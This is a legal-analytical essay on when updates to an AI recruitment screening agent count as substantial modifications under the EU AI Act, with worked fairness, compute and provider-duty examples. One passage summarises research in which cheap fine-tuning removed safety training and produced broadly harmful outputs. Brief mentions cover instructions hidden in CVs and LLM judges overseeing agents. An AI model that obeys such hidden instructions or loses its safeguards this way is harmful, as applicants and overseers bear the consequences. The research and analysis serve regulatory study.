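Suppose the screening agent's scores come from a small model that the vendor trains itself, while the language model reads the applications and handles the correspondence. The vendor's first assessment, in January 2028, includes a plan to retrain the scoring model every month on the latest twelve months of applications. The vendor may install each new version if its accuracy is at least 85% and its ratio of selection rates is at least 0.90. This ratio is the share of applicants over fifty who reach the shortlist divided by the share of those under fifty who do.

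The vendor tests each version on its fixed set of 800 applications from people under fifty and 200 from people over fifty:

| Version | Accuracy | Under fifty, shortlisted | Over fifty, shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 86% | 240 (30%) | 58 (29%) | 0.97 |
| Month 1 | 86% | 240 (30%) | 58 (29%) | 0.97 |
| Month 2 | 87% | 240 (30%) | 57 (28.5%) | 0.95 |
| Month 3 | 87% | 240 (30%) | 56 (28%) | 0.93 |
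| Month 4 | 88% | 240 (30%) | 55 (27.5%) | 0.92 |
| Month 5 | 88% | 240 (30%) | 52 (26%) | 0.87 |

The plan covers the versions from months one to four, even though older applicants do slightly worse over that time. It does not cover the fifth version, which is more accurate than the original but falls below the minimum ratio.

If the vendor tests the fifth version before installing it and keeps the fourth in use, it has not modified the system. If it installs the fifth version anyway, the plan does not cover the change. The change is not automatically a substantial modification, because the Act sets no minimum ratio and Article 3(23) still requires an effect on compliance. But the vendor chose 0.90 as its test of continued compliance, so it would have trouble arguing that a ratio of 0.87 has no effect on compliance. Lowering the minimum to 0.85 in June would not help, because the exception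 covers only what the vendor pre-determined in the initial assessment.

The result also depends on details that a careless plan would omit. The fifth version might have passed if the plan had instead allowed a gap of five percentage points between the two selection rates, because the actual gap is four. The vendor must also name the groups, because the ratio between women's and men's selection rates could be 0.98 in the same month. It must define "accuracy" too, since agreement with the retailer's past decisions is a different measure from agreement with a panel of independent recruiters.

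The choice of test data matters just as much. If the vendor used that month's real applicants instead of the fixed set, an unusually strong group of older applicants could raise the ratio above 0.90 without any improvement in the model. A fixed set avoids this problem but becomes less reliable with reuse, because the vendor's engineers learn a little about it from each month's results and may build models that do well on those 1,000 applications but less well on others. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this when they reuse test data.

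Finally, the plan has to specify what happens after a failed test. The fifth version missed the minimum by two people, since 54 older applicants on the shortlist would have given a ratio of exactly 0.90. Under the American guidance, the manufacturer records the failure and does not install the change. It may test again only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. A vendor following this rule could not keep retraining the model with slightly different settings until one version passed. The vendor could decide how to allow for chance in so small a group, as long as it does so before seeing the results.

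A version that passes can still cause problems for its users. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, argue that users learn from experience when to trust a system, and that a permitted update can make this experience unreliable without their knowing. Because reporting every update would overwhelm users, they propose notifying them only when a change exceeds a set threshold. For example, the vendor might tell recruiters whenever more than 5% of test applicants move on or off the shortlist, even if the version meets both of the plan's conditions.

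### How broad a plan may be

The retraining plan covers only one component, one kind of data and one schedule. The vendor has good reason to make its next plan broader, because the more changes a provider foresees in the first assessment, the fewer new assessments it will need. Schnurr describes the scope of the first assessment as a strategic choice, because it determines in advance how the work of reassessment will be divided among the companies involved.

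The broadest plan would let the vendor change any part of the agent as long as the agent still met Articles 8 to 15. The rule on new assessments would then have almost no effect, because no compliant change could be a substantial modification on compliance grounds, and a non-compliant change would be unlawful anyway.

The Act's wording seems to rule this out. Article 43(4) covers *changes* that the provider has pre-determined, but this plan specifies only a result. The vendor also could not produce test reports for changes it had not identified.

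But the requirement to assess each change cannot mean that the provider must have tested the changed system itself. The model that the vendor will train in May does not exist in January, so that reading would rule out any planned retraining. In January, the vendor can assess the retraining procedure and its limits. It could replay three years of old applications, retraining the model each month, and record which versions the tests would have stopped. It could also train a few deliberately unfair models to check that the tests catch them. It could then include the results in its reports.

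The vendor also has to defend the worst version its plan allows. It releases a system with 86% accuracy and a ratio of 0.97, but by permitting 85% and 0.90 in the plan, it is in effect declaring in January that a system with those results would comply. This limits how broad a plan can honestly be, since each looser threshold adds worse systems that the provider has to justify. The FDA similarly writes that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes.

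There is a good case for broad plans. Freyer and colleagues point out that a fixed model gradually loses accuracy as patients and medical practice change, and that manufacturers often sell fixed models anyway because of the cost of a new assessment. Recruitment has the same problem, because jobs and applicants change. A broad plan with strict tests may be better for applicants than a narrow one that keeps an ageing model in use. This argument works well for retraining on the same kind of data, where the old tests still measure the main risks. It is weaker for new functions, which can introduce risks the tests weren't designed to find.

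What a plan can allow depends largely on who reviews it. The FDA can ask for revisions, or authorise the device only after the manufacturer withdraws the plan. Freyer and colleagues report that manufacturers in the United States get only as much flexibility as the regulator will accept. Under the AI Act, an outside body that has certified a biometric system examines any later change that could affect compliance. It can approve the change with a supplement to the certificate instead of requiring a full new assessment (Annex VII, point 4.7). The recruitment vendor has no such body and approves its own plan.

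The vendor has a reason to be specific, because an authority might later reject a vague plan, and every update made under it could then turn out to be a substantial modification that nobody assessed. That risk is serious in theory, but it will influence vendors only if authorities actually inspect these files. The Commission's guidelines could help by setting minimum contents for a plan. A simple test would be to give an outside engineer only the plan and a new version, and see whether they could decide if the plan covers it. A plan to "maintain acceptable performance" would fail this test, but the retraining plan would pass once it named its metrics, groups, test data and response to failure.

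### An agent with an open set of tools

Suppose the vendor wants to let the retailer connect any tool to the agent, such as web search, a reference-checking service or software that analyses video interviews. Any of these could change the agent's scores, and in January the vendor cannot list or test everything the retailer might connect.

Opinions differ on whether change control plans can cover such systems. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a paper on medical agents, presents them as the central regulatory mechanism for everything from ordinary fine-tuning to agents that improve themselves. Freyer and colleagues argue that the plans cover only changes the manufacturer can anticipate, and so do not suit agents that query databases whose contents keep changing. Their argument is the stronger one as long as regulators expect a short list of specific changes, because a manufacturer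 cannot write such a list for an agent with an open set of tools.

The vendor could still honestly promise that the agent will never reject an applicant or edit its own instructions, whatever tools the retailer connects, because ordinary software outside the model enforces those limits. It could also separate the tools that affect scores from those that do not. If the scoring step never receives text from the calendar or the email program, the vendor can plan in broad terms for new calendars and email programs and include a test that the separation holds.

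Tools that do feed into the scores need more caution. The vendor might promise to repeat its tests with each new tool connected and to block any tool that fails, but passing may show little about how the tool would affect real applicants. For example, if the test applications come from invented people, a web search will find nothing about them, and the scores will barely move. With real applicants, the search might return photographs, old news stories or posts about a pregnancy. To test such a tool, the vendor would need new data designed around this risk, which amounts to much of a new assessment.

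The vendor may also want a second language model to check the agent's written reasons for each score, since people cannot read thousands of them every month. Standards for such "judges" are unsettled. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for them. It also notes that in a 2026 discussion paper the agency asks how to evaluate an automated supervisor but does not say what evidence a change selected by a judge needs. At a minimum, the vendor should fix the judge's version in the plan, because an update to the judge could otherwise make a failing agent pass.

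Even a tool that the vendor named and tested in January can return different material in June, and web search results change every day. The vendor can promise to repeat the tests every week and disconnect the tool after a failed test, but it cannot promise that the agent will stay within its thresholds between tests.

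## Retraining, fine-tuning and replacing the underlying model

A vendor will also make updates that no plan covers, and must decide whether each one affects compliance. That depends largely on which of the four layers in Schnurr's typology changes: the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the oversight. At the model layer, he lists fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) on different data, training on new human feedback, distillation (training one model on another's outputs), changes to the architecture, new kinds of input such as video, and "unlearning", which removes something the model has learned.

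Schnurr's recruitment case includes three ordinary updates. The retailer's HR department retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and later changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist. The vendor replaces the language model with a newer version. Schnurr does not decide whether any of the three is a substantial modification, and asks for official guidance. On the intermediate meaning of "affected", the answer in each case depends on whether the January evidence still supports the vendor's declaration of conformity.

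### Retraining on newer data

Retraining keeps the model's design and method and changes only the data. Schnurr describes a routine retraining on fresh data of the same kind, but notes that performance may shift slightly across demographic groups as a side effect. That shift is the most likely reason for a routine retraining to count as a substantial modification. Suppose the retailer opens twenty shops near universities, and the share of applicants over fifty falls from 20% to 6%. In a training set of 10,000 applications, the model learns from 600 applicants over fifty instead of 2,000, and it may score that group less reliably even though the code is unchanged.

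Rerunning the fixed test applications, with separate results for each group, would reveal most such problems. The vendor also needs evidence about the training data, because Article 10 of the Act requires that data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. A retrained model could pass every test even if the vendor had no record of where the new data came from, which groups it includes, or who decided the right answers.

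The right answers are especially hard to get in recruitment, because recruiters mostly interview applicants whom the agent ranked highly, and the retailer never learns how applicants who weren't interviewed would have done. A model trained on those interviews learns partly from the agent's own earlier rankings. Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk of such feedback loops in systems that continue to learn. One way is to have recruiters assess a random sample of applications without seeing the agent's scores, and to use that sample in both training and testing.

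Retraining is probably not a substantial modification if the new data is of the same kind and the test results hold. This may not be true for new kinds of data. In the main version of Schnurr's case, the retailer adds performance reviews and attendance records, which had not been used to train or validate the model. Attendance records can reveal illness or parental leave, and a test set of ordinary job applications would not show how the model uses these records.

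### Replacing the language model

Of the three updates, replacing the language model is the most likely to be substantial, unless the vendor assessed the replacement in advance. In Schnurr's version of this case, the new model significantly affects predictive accuracy, so the change is fairly easy to classify. A replacement that leaves accuracy the same is harder to classify.

Suppose the old and new models each get 86% of the 1,000 test applications right, so each makes 140 errors. If they share only 60 of those errors, the new model corrects 80 old errors and makes 80 new ones. Overall accuracy is unchanged, but 160 applicants get a different result. The vendor would have to check who those applicants are. If the new errors fall mainly on older applicants, the January results for age groups no longer describe the agent.

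The fixed set may also miss faults inside the process. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe a typical screening process in five stages: software extracts information from each CV, converts it into lists of numbers, scores it against the job description and produces a shortlist, and then recruiters decide. In their scenario, another company's general-purpose model does the work in the first three stages, and replacing it can disturb each of them differently:

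- The new model may extract facts differently, for example by reading "2019 to present" as one year of experience.
- Its lists of numbers are not comparable with those from the old model, so the vendor has to convert the stored job descriptions again.
- Its scores may run higher or lower overall, so a cut-off of 0.80 may admit twice as many people as before.

Testing each stage separately would find these faults more easily than comparing final shortlists, where two faults can partly cancel out. The vendor also needs to repeat its robustness tests, because the new model may be more likely to follow instructions that an applicant has hidden in white text in a CV.

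The model's supplier holds some of the relevant evidence. Punzi and colleagues, who developed a compliance checklist with an Italian bank's software and compliance teams, point out that the company building the recruitment system is responsible for its compliance but may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the supplier. If the company does not know what changed in the new model's training, it has no good basis for testing less. It may also be unable to keep using the old model, because suppliers decide when to retire old versions.

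The vendor will often rewrite the agent's instructions to suit the new model. The legal question then concerns the new model with the new instructions, because the vendor releases them together. If this combination fails a test, testing the old model with the new instructions and the new model with the old ones helps to find the cause.

### Scoring weights, data sources and supporting software

Schnurr's scoring-weights variant belongs to the second layer, the system around the model. The HR department uses a settings screen that the vendor supplied, so no code or training data changes, but the results can change a great deal. Take two applicants, scored from 0 to 10 on three criteria, and a cut-off of 7:

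| | Customer service | Shop experience | Weekend availability | Total with weights 50/30/20 | Total with weights 20/30/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 9 | 8 | 3 | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| Applicant B | 6 | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

Only A reaches the shortlist under the original weights, and only B does under the new ones. The retailer may want this change, but it becomes a compliance problem if the new weights exclude some groups more than before. That is quite possible here, since people with caring duties or religious commitments may be less free at weekends.

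The evidence for this case takes little work to produce if the agent has recorded a score for each criterion. The vendor can then recalculate all 1,000 totals in a spreadsheet, without running the model, and compare the selection rates with those from January.

Whether the vendor foresaw the change depends on what it tested. A settings screen that accepts any weights is weak evidence that it did, because the vendor cannot have assessed every combination. A screen that limits each weight to a range is better evidence, provided the vendor tested the range. Testing only the extreme settings is not quite enough. They give each applicant's highest and lowest totals, because the total changes linearly with the weights, but the ratio between two groups' selection rates jumps whenever an applicant crosses the cut-off and can be lowest at a setting in between.

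Lowering the cut-off may also weaken human oversight, even though every score stays the same. The agent's January shortlist had 298 of the 1,000 test applicants. If a lower cut-off raises this number to 500 and the recruiters have no more time than before, they spend about 40% less time on each person.

Changes to supporting software can matter as much as changes to a model's weights. Ferrario and Hatherley include changes to data pipelines and software dependencies among the updates that can alter a system's outputs. For example, a new version of the program that reads PDF files might read straight across a two-column CV and mix job titles with home addresses, so applicants who used that layout would score worse. The vendor would catch this only if its test set contained the original PDF files, because testing on plain text skips the faulty step.

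### Safeguards

Schnurr lists reconfigured input or output filters, replaced guardrails and changed safety thresholds as changes at the third layer. Suppose the agent has a filter that removes names, photographs and dates of birth before scoring, and the vendor replaces it with a cheaper one that leaves in graduation years, from which a model can infer age. Overall accuracy might rise slightly, so the main test would not detect the problem.

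A paired test would show whether an update changed how the system treats age. The vendor takes 200 applications and makes two versions of each that differ only in the graduation year. If the two versions fell on different sides of the cut-off in 4 pairs in January and in 26 pairs after the update, the January evidence on age no longer holds. The change is then substantial unless the vendor had assessed it in advance.

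Stricter safeguards need testing too. A filter that blocks suspicious text to stop hidden instructions may also block genuine applications from people who describe their work in computer security. The vendor should therefore count both the attacks that get through and the genuine applications the filter blocks.

Removing a safeguard that ordinary software enforces is easier to judge. Under the January baseline, the agent may not reject anyone. If the vendor lifts that restriction, the agent has a new function with an obvious new risk, and the permissions file is enough to prove it. Tests would still help show how serious the risk is, but the vendor can see without them that the January assessment did not cover the new function.

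### Arrangements for human oversight

Many changes to human oversight come from software updates rather than staffing changes. Suppose the January version shows recruiters the reasons for each score and makes them approve candidates one at a time. An update then hides the reasons behind a link and adds a button to approve the whole shortlist. This update plausibly affects compliance with Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

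The fixed test applications cannot show whether the change affects human oversight, since the scores are unchanged. The vendor would have to test recruiters. It could give them twenty shortlists, each with one planted error, and count how many errors they notice with each version of the screen. A fall from fourteen to five would be strong evidence that the old assessment of human oversight no longer applies. Few vendors are likely to run such a test for what looks like a change of layout, so substantial modifications will probably go unnoticed most often in cases like this.

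Schnurr also puts transfers of responsibility for monitoring in this layer. A new contract that makes the retailer responsible for collecting performance data does not by itself seem to meet the definition in Article 3(23), which refers only to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, because the duty to monitor a released system is in Article 72. But Article 9 requires the provider to use monitoring data in its risk management, so compliance with Article 9 is affected if the data stops reaching the vendor under the new contract.

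### How medical-device guidance sorts software changes

A vendor might reasonably want something simpler than a separate test for every layer, such as the flowcharts in MDCG 2020-3, the guidance on changes to older medical devices, which Schnurr recommends as a model. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2020-3*, an explanation for device makers, describes a main chart with sub-charts for changes of purpose, design and software, among others. A manufacturer that concludes that a change is not significant must document its reasons and produce them on request, according to SQS's *MDCG 2020-3*, another summary.

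As OpenRegulatory lists them, the software questions concern changes to the architecture or an algorithm, the replacement of user input, new features or connections, and new ways of presenting data. The design, software and materials charts each finish by asking whether the change worsens the balance of benefit and risk, Emergo by UL reports. Applied to the screening agent, the questions might work out like this:

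| Question | Change to the screening agent that would count |
|---|---|
| Does the algorithm or architecture change? | A different language model |
| Does an automatic loop replace something the user had to enter? | Booking interviews without a recruiter's approval |
| Is there a new diagnostic or therapeutic feature, or a new connection to other systems? | Analysis of video interviews, and perhaps a second calendar |
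| Does the software present data in a new way? | Hiding the reasons for each score |
| Does the balance of benefit and risk get worse? | A less accurate shortlist |

An engineer can answer the first four questions before running any tests, which is an advantage. But the chart handles retraining poorly. A form that OpenRegulatory offers to manufacturers gives a change in an algorithm's "prediction principle" as an example for the first question, and a model retrained by the same method keeps its principle. The group-level shift that matters most in recruitment would therefore come up only at the last question, where a gain in overall accuracy might outweigh it. A second calendar, however, could count as a significant change even though it doesn't affect the ranking.

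OpenRegulatory criticises the guidance for treating a change as significant whenever it brings a new risk that needs a control measure. It would instead ask whether the device's overall risk has increased. That test may suit medical devices, but it would not suit the AI Act, because a system has to meet each of the Act's requirements separately.

Schnurr mainly borrows the format of MDCG 2020-3, a flowchart with examples of changes that do and do not count as significant. He wants the Commission to adapt the contents to AI and to the many sectors the Act covers. A flowchart for the AI Act would need at least one more question, on whether results have changed for any group of affected people.

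### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

A vendor that fine-tunes its supplier's language model faces a second legal test, which decides whether it becomes the provider of the modified *model*, with the duties in Chapter V. The Act does not say when this happens. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modifier's own training uses more than a third of the compute (the number of arithmetic operations) used to train the original model.

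Modifiers often do not know the original figure. If they cannot be expected to know it and cannot estimate it, one of two fixed thresholds applies:

- about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the Act's class for the most capable models
- about 3.3 × 10²² operations for any other general-purpose model.

These thresholds are a third of the levels above which the Commission presumes systemic risk (10²⁵) and normally treats a model as general-purpose (10²³). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a law firm's summary, notes that the draft guidelines set the second level ten times lower, at 10²².

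A modifier that crosses the threshold must document its modification, have a copyright policy for the data it used, and publish a summary of that data. These duties do not cover the original training. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks.

The rule never applies to the model's own maker. The European Commission treats all the maker's work on the model after the main training run starts as part of the same model, whether before or after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final texts, reports that the final version makes this explicit. The Commission suggests that when a customer fine-tunes a model through the supplier's online service, control over the model's parameters (the numbers it has learned) may be important in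 deciding who modified it.

The Commission does not appear to have revised these thresholds by early December 2026, and its page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* mentions no revision. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on these models to April and July 2026, but it gives the same figure of 10²³, so the dates are probably errors for 2025. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026.

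### A fine-tune of 70 billion parameters

For large language models of the usual design, the European Commission offers the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Suppose the vendor fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on one billion tokens, which is about 500,000 job applications at 2,000 tokens each. Then

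C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁹) = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

If the supplier used 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train the original model, the threshold is 10²⁴ operations, about 2,400 times what the fine-tune used.

The model has the same number of parameters in both calculations, so P cancels out and the rule depends only on the amount of training data. A modifier has to train on more than a third as many tokens as the supplier did. Here the supplier used about 7.1 trillion tokens, so the vendor would need about 2.4 trillion, or 1.2 billion job applications.

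If the vendor could not find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10²², and the fine-tune would still be about 80 times below it. This fallback is 30 times lower than the true threshold in this example, so a company planning a very large modification has good reason to ask its supplier for the figure. The guidelines allow an error of 30% in such estimates, which is too small to put this fine-tune over either threshold.

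### When the two tests give different answers

The vendor's fine-tune leaves the supplier as the provider of the model, but it may still substantially modify the screening agent. Suppose the 500,000 applications include the decisions made at the time by the retailer's recruiters, who tended to pass over older people. The fine-tuned model learns this pattern, and the ratio of selection rates falls from 0.97 to 0.80. The January evidence no longer supports the declaration, and if the vendor had not assessed the change in advance, the agent needs a new conformity assessment.

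The tests can also differ in the other direction, as the last row here shows:

| Change | Does the company making it become the model's provider? | Is the screening agent substantially modified? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor fine-tunes the model on past hiring decisions | No, the compute is far too small | Yes, if unplanned and the results for older applicants shift |
| The supplier retrains its own model heavily, and the vendor installs the result | No, the supplier already is the provider, and it counts as the same model | Probably, if unplanned |
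| The vendor removes the filter for age clues | No, this involves no training | Probably, if unplanned |
| The vendor trains a small model well past the one-third mark and uses it only to word interview invitations | Yes | Probably not, if the ranking never uses it |

The results differ because the two rules have different purposes. The one-third rule determines who should document a model that many companies may build on, and it compares amounts of training. Article 3(23) protects the people affected by a particular system, and it compares that system with its assessed baseline. A vendor cannot use the result under one rule as evidence for the other. For example, staying below the compute threshold does not show how older applicants fare.

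Schnurr notes that a recital exempts models used for purely internal processes from the model rules, but only if the process is not essential to a product or service for third parties, the model has no systemic risk, and its use does not affect individuals' rights. A retailer that crossed the threshold by modifying a model to rank job applicants could not rely on this exemption, because ranking applicants affects their rights.

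### Whether compute is a good measure of change

The main objection to the one-third rule is that a little training can change a model's behaviour a lot. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the model's safety, but by less.

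In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. If each example had 500 tokens, the same training on the 70-billion-parameter model would use roughly 1/800,000 of the compute set by the one-third threshold.

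In a control experiment, they trained another copy on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class, and that copy did not show the broad change. The two fine-tunes used similar amounts of compute but had very different effects, so no compute threshold, however low, could have separated them. These training sets were deliberately extreme, and a recruitment vendor's data would look nothing like them. But the finding on harmless data suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can also have unintended effects, which a vendor would miss if it tested only the ranking.

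The counting rules also leave gaps. The European Commission does not count the compute used to train a "parent" model in distillation, so a modifier can transfer abilities from a much stronger model while adding little to the official compute count. Adding new tools, instructions or filters uses no training compute.

An alternative is to measure behaviour directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out two approaches. One compares the original and modified models, either by their profiles of abilities or by their answers to the same questions. The other uses proxies such as the compute and data used in the modification. The study is part of a series that informed the guidelines, according to the European Commission (2025). The guidelines adopted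 a proxy.

The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but defends its use because the many companies that may be affected need a criterion that is simple to check. The Stack, a technology news site, reports a spokesperson's remark that many European businesses do not develop their own general-purpose models. With a compute limit, such companies can calculate before they start training whether the model rules will apply, whereas a behavioural test produces a result only afterwards, and that result depends on which questions the tester chose. The Commission also describes the rule as mainly forward-looking, since few modifications currently reach the threshold.

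This defence is fairly convincing for assigning paperwork about models, but weaker for safety, because removing safeguards from the most capable models is among the modifications that need the least compute. The guidelines call the one-third figure only "indicative", and the underlying test is still a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore, in principle, treat someone who makes a dangerous fine-tune with little compute as a new provider. It has not said when it would do so, and a modifier would have trouble predicting it.

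There is much less reason to use a proxy for a high-risk system, because the provider already has a fixed purpose, a set of test applications and a record of earlier results. The vendor of the screening agent can compare the old and new versions' answers for each applicant, for little more than the cost of running the agent 1,000 times. This comparison is one of the direct measures that Pacchiardi and colleagues describe.

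## Changes of purpose, and who becomes the provider

Comparing an agent's answers before and after an update cannot reveal a change of purpose, such as using the screening agent to choose staff for promotion. If the retailer's HR department starts doing this without altering the software, the retailer, not the vendor, has changed the purpose, which raises the question of who must carry out the new conformity assessment.

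### Three ways to become a provider

Article 25 deals with this under the title "Responsibilities along the AI value chain", as the European Commission's *Article 25*, a page with the amended text, shows. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service (Article 25(1)(a))
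- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk (Article 25(1)(b))
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk (Article 25(1)(c)).

If the retailer renames the vendor's agent "ShopHire" and offers it to its franchisees, the retailer becomes the provider even if it doesn't change the software. A contract can leave the provider's duties with the vendor in this case, but the Act does not allow that for a substantial modification or a new high-risk purpose.

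Using the screening agent for promotions falls under Article 25(1)(b), because the agent was already high-risk. Schnurr gives an example of Article 25(1)(c) in which a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool inserts a job description and a batch of CVs into a fixed template, sends the text to the chat system, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it gave the chat system a new purpose, even though it made no technical change to it. The compute threshold for modified models is irrelevant because the company trained nothing.

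It makes more sense to treat the retailer's new purpose for the screening agent as a change to the system, although the text does not settle the point. The retailer might argue that it is in a better position than this company because Article 25(1)(b) requires a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as "a change to an AI system", and it changed nothing in the agent. This argument is weak because it would make a company a provider for repurposing an ordinary chatbot but not for repurposing a system that the Act already classifies as high-risk.

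### What the original provider still owes

Under Article 25(2), the vendor stops being the provider of the specific system the retailer has changed. It remains the provider of the copies its other customers use. It must also cooperate closely with the retailer, supplying the necessary information and any technical access and other help the retailer can reasonably expect, particularly for the conformity assessment. The retailer needs this help because it does not know how the vendor built or tested the agent. Schnurr wants guidance on which documents the original provider should hand over, what access is reasonable and how far trade secrets limit the duty.

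An original provider can exclude the duty by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. That wording seems to fit only Article 25(1)(c), because a system that is already high-risk cannot be changed into one. The seller of a general office assistant can therefore use the exclusion, but the vendor of the screening agent probably cannot. Schnurr adds that the Act does not specify where the restriction must appear or whether the original provider must back it up with technical safeguards.

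Even a valid exclusion may not end the seller's duties. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, access and help that the provider needs, and it does not exempt sellers that have excluded high-risk uses. Schnurr considers it unclear whether such a seller still owes this help when a customer builds its assistant into a recruiting tool anyway. If it does, the exclusion gives sellers little protection, because most customers who turn the assistant into a high-risk system will do so by building it into something else. Article 25(4) may be better read as covering only companies that knowingly supply a high-risk system, but the text does not contain that limit.

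The vendor may not find out that it has been replaced as provider. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. He also doubts that the seller of a general-purpose system with many customers could monitor what they all do with it. The retailer might not realise that it has become a provider either, if its HR department sees the promotion ranking as just another use of software it already paid for.

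### From shop jobs to all jobs, and then to promotions

In the mildest of Schnurr's recruitment variants, the retailer extends the system from entry-level shop jobs to every job it advertises. It still uses the system only for outside candidates and adds no data or functions. All these jobs fall under the same listed use, recruitment, in point 4(a) of Annex III. Schnurr regards such an expansion within one listed use as ambiguous and asks the Commission to set a threshold of significance.

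Read literally, the definition has no such threshold. An intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use", and the vendor assessed its agent for entry-level shop jobs. Adding even one stockroom job would therefore modify the purpose. The outcome would then depend heavily on how the vendor worded its instructions. If the vendor had written "jobs in shops and warehouses", the stockroom job would be covered.

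A more sensible test is whether the new use involves different people, different criteria or a different decision from those in the first assessment. By this test, adding the stockroom jobs would not change the purpose, because stockroom applicants resemble shop applicants and the retailer can judge them on much the same competency profile. Adding regional managers would change it, because the vendor's 1,000 test applications contain no candidates for management and the profile has no criterion for leading a team. The vendor also measured its selection ratio of 0.97 between older and younger applicants on people seeking entry-level work, so the retailer cannot infer from it how the agent would treat a manager with thirty years' experience.

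Promotions are the clearest case, because they come under a different listed use, point 4(b) of Annex III. Schnurr thinks a move from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial. In its draft classification guidelines, the European Commission describes point 4(b) as covering what happens after recruitment, and treats a failure to promote someone as a decision too.

The retailer would become the provider in the manager and promotion cases, unless the vendor had already assessed those uses. The retailer would usually spend less by asking the vendor to assess the new use and release it as the vendor's own, since the vendor already has the documents and the test set.

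The high-risk rules don't cover some uses of AI in employee promotions. In one of the Commission's examples, managers finish their promotion reports, including the ratings, and an AI writing assistant then improves the wording and flags language that may be biased. The assistant is exempt because it improves completed human work without changing the outcome.

### An office assistant that reads CVs

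A change of purpose is harder to identify in a general-purpose assistant, because there is no assessed baseline to compare a new use against. In another of Schnurr's cases, a company licenses an assistant for all its employees. HR staff still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some also use it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. He finds it unclear whether this use is close enough to recruitment to make the company a provider under Article 25(1)(c).

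The European Commission's draft helps with part of the problem. A tool that converts file formats or sorts degrees into standard categories can count as preparatory if it gives no weight to what it finds. A tool that assesses how well a candidate's profile matches the job description is high-risk. Evaluating someone's suitability from personal data is also likely to be profiling, which rules out the exemptions. Applied to requests that a recruiter might type, the draft suggests the following:

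| Request to the assistant | Probable treatment of a tool intended for this | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Put these CVs into one format | Exempt | It makes no judgement about anyone |
| Summarise each CV in five lines | Unclear, perhaps exempt | It assesses nobody, but it chooses which facts the recruiter sees |
| Compare the candidates' skills and experience in a table | Unclear | Copying out dates is factual, but grading skills is an evaluation |
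| Rate each candidate's fit with the job description | High-risk | It assesses suitability |
| Pick the best three | High-risk | It produces a shortlist |

The summary is the most awkward of these because its effect depends on how the recruiter uses it. Leaving out a candidate's two years as a team leader does little harm if the recruiter reads the full CV afterwards, but the candidate could miss out on an interview if the recruiter reads only the five-line summary.

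The table also covers only half of the legal test. It classifies tools by the use their makers intend, but the assistant's seller may never have intended it for recruitment. In that case, the test requires that someone at the company *modified* the assistant's purpose, and it is doubtful whether one recruiter typing one request does that.

### Where to draw the line

If a single request were enough to change an assistant's intended purpose, a firm with forty employees would become a provider when its only recruiter asked the assistant to pick the best three of nine candidates. The firm would then need a risk management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for software it cannot inspect. If the seller had excluded high-risk uses, the firm could not demand its help under Article 25(2) either. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers,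 contrary to the Act's aim of proportionate rules. One of his examples is a university whose lecturers use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then grade students' answers against the solutions by hand.

A high threshold, under which only building a dedicated recruiting tool would count as a change of purpose, would cover too little. Say a retailer receives 5,000 applications, and its recruiters paste them into the assistant in batches of fifty and ask for the best five in each. The assistant puts 500 people forward, and nobody reads the other 4,500 applications. The assistant is doing the screening agent's job without having been tested for age or sex bias. The retailer also wouldn't have the duties of a deployer of a high-risk system, such as telling applicants that it uses one.

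A workable test would be whether the company has adopted the use. Good evidence of that would include a written instruction, a shared template, a training session, or a regular practice that managers know about and allow. These are the closest things a deployer has to the instructions and sales material that define a provider's intended purpose. A recruiter who breaks company policy once would be misusing the assistant, while the retailer with 5,000 applications would be a provider. This test would reward managers for not looking, so authorities would also have to count practices that managers could easily have discovered.

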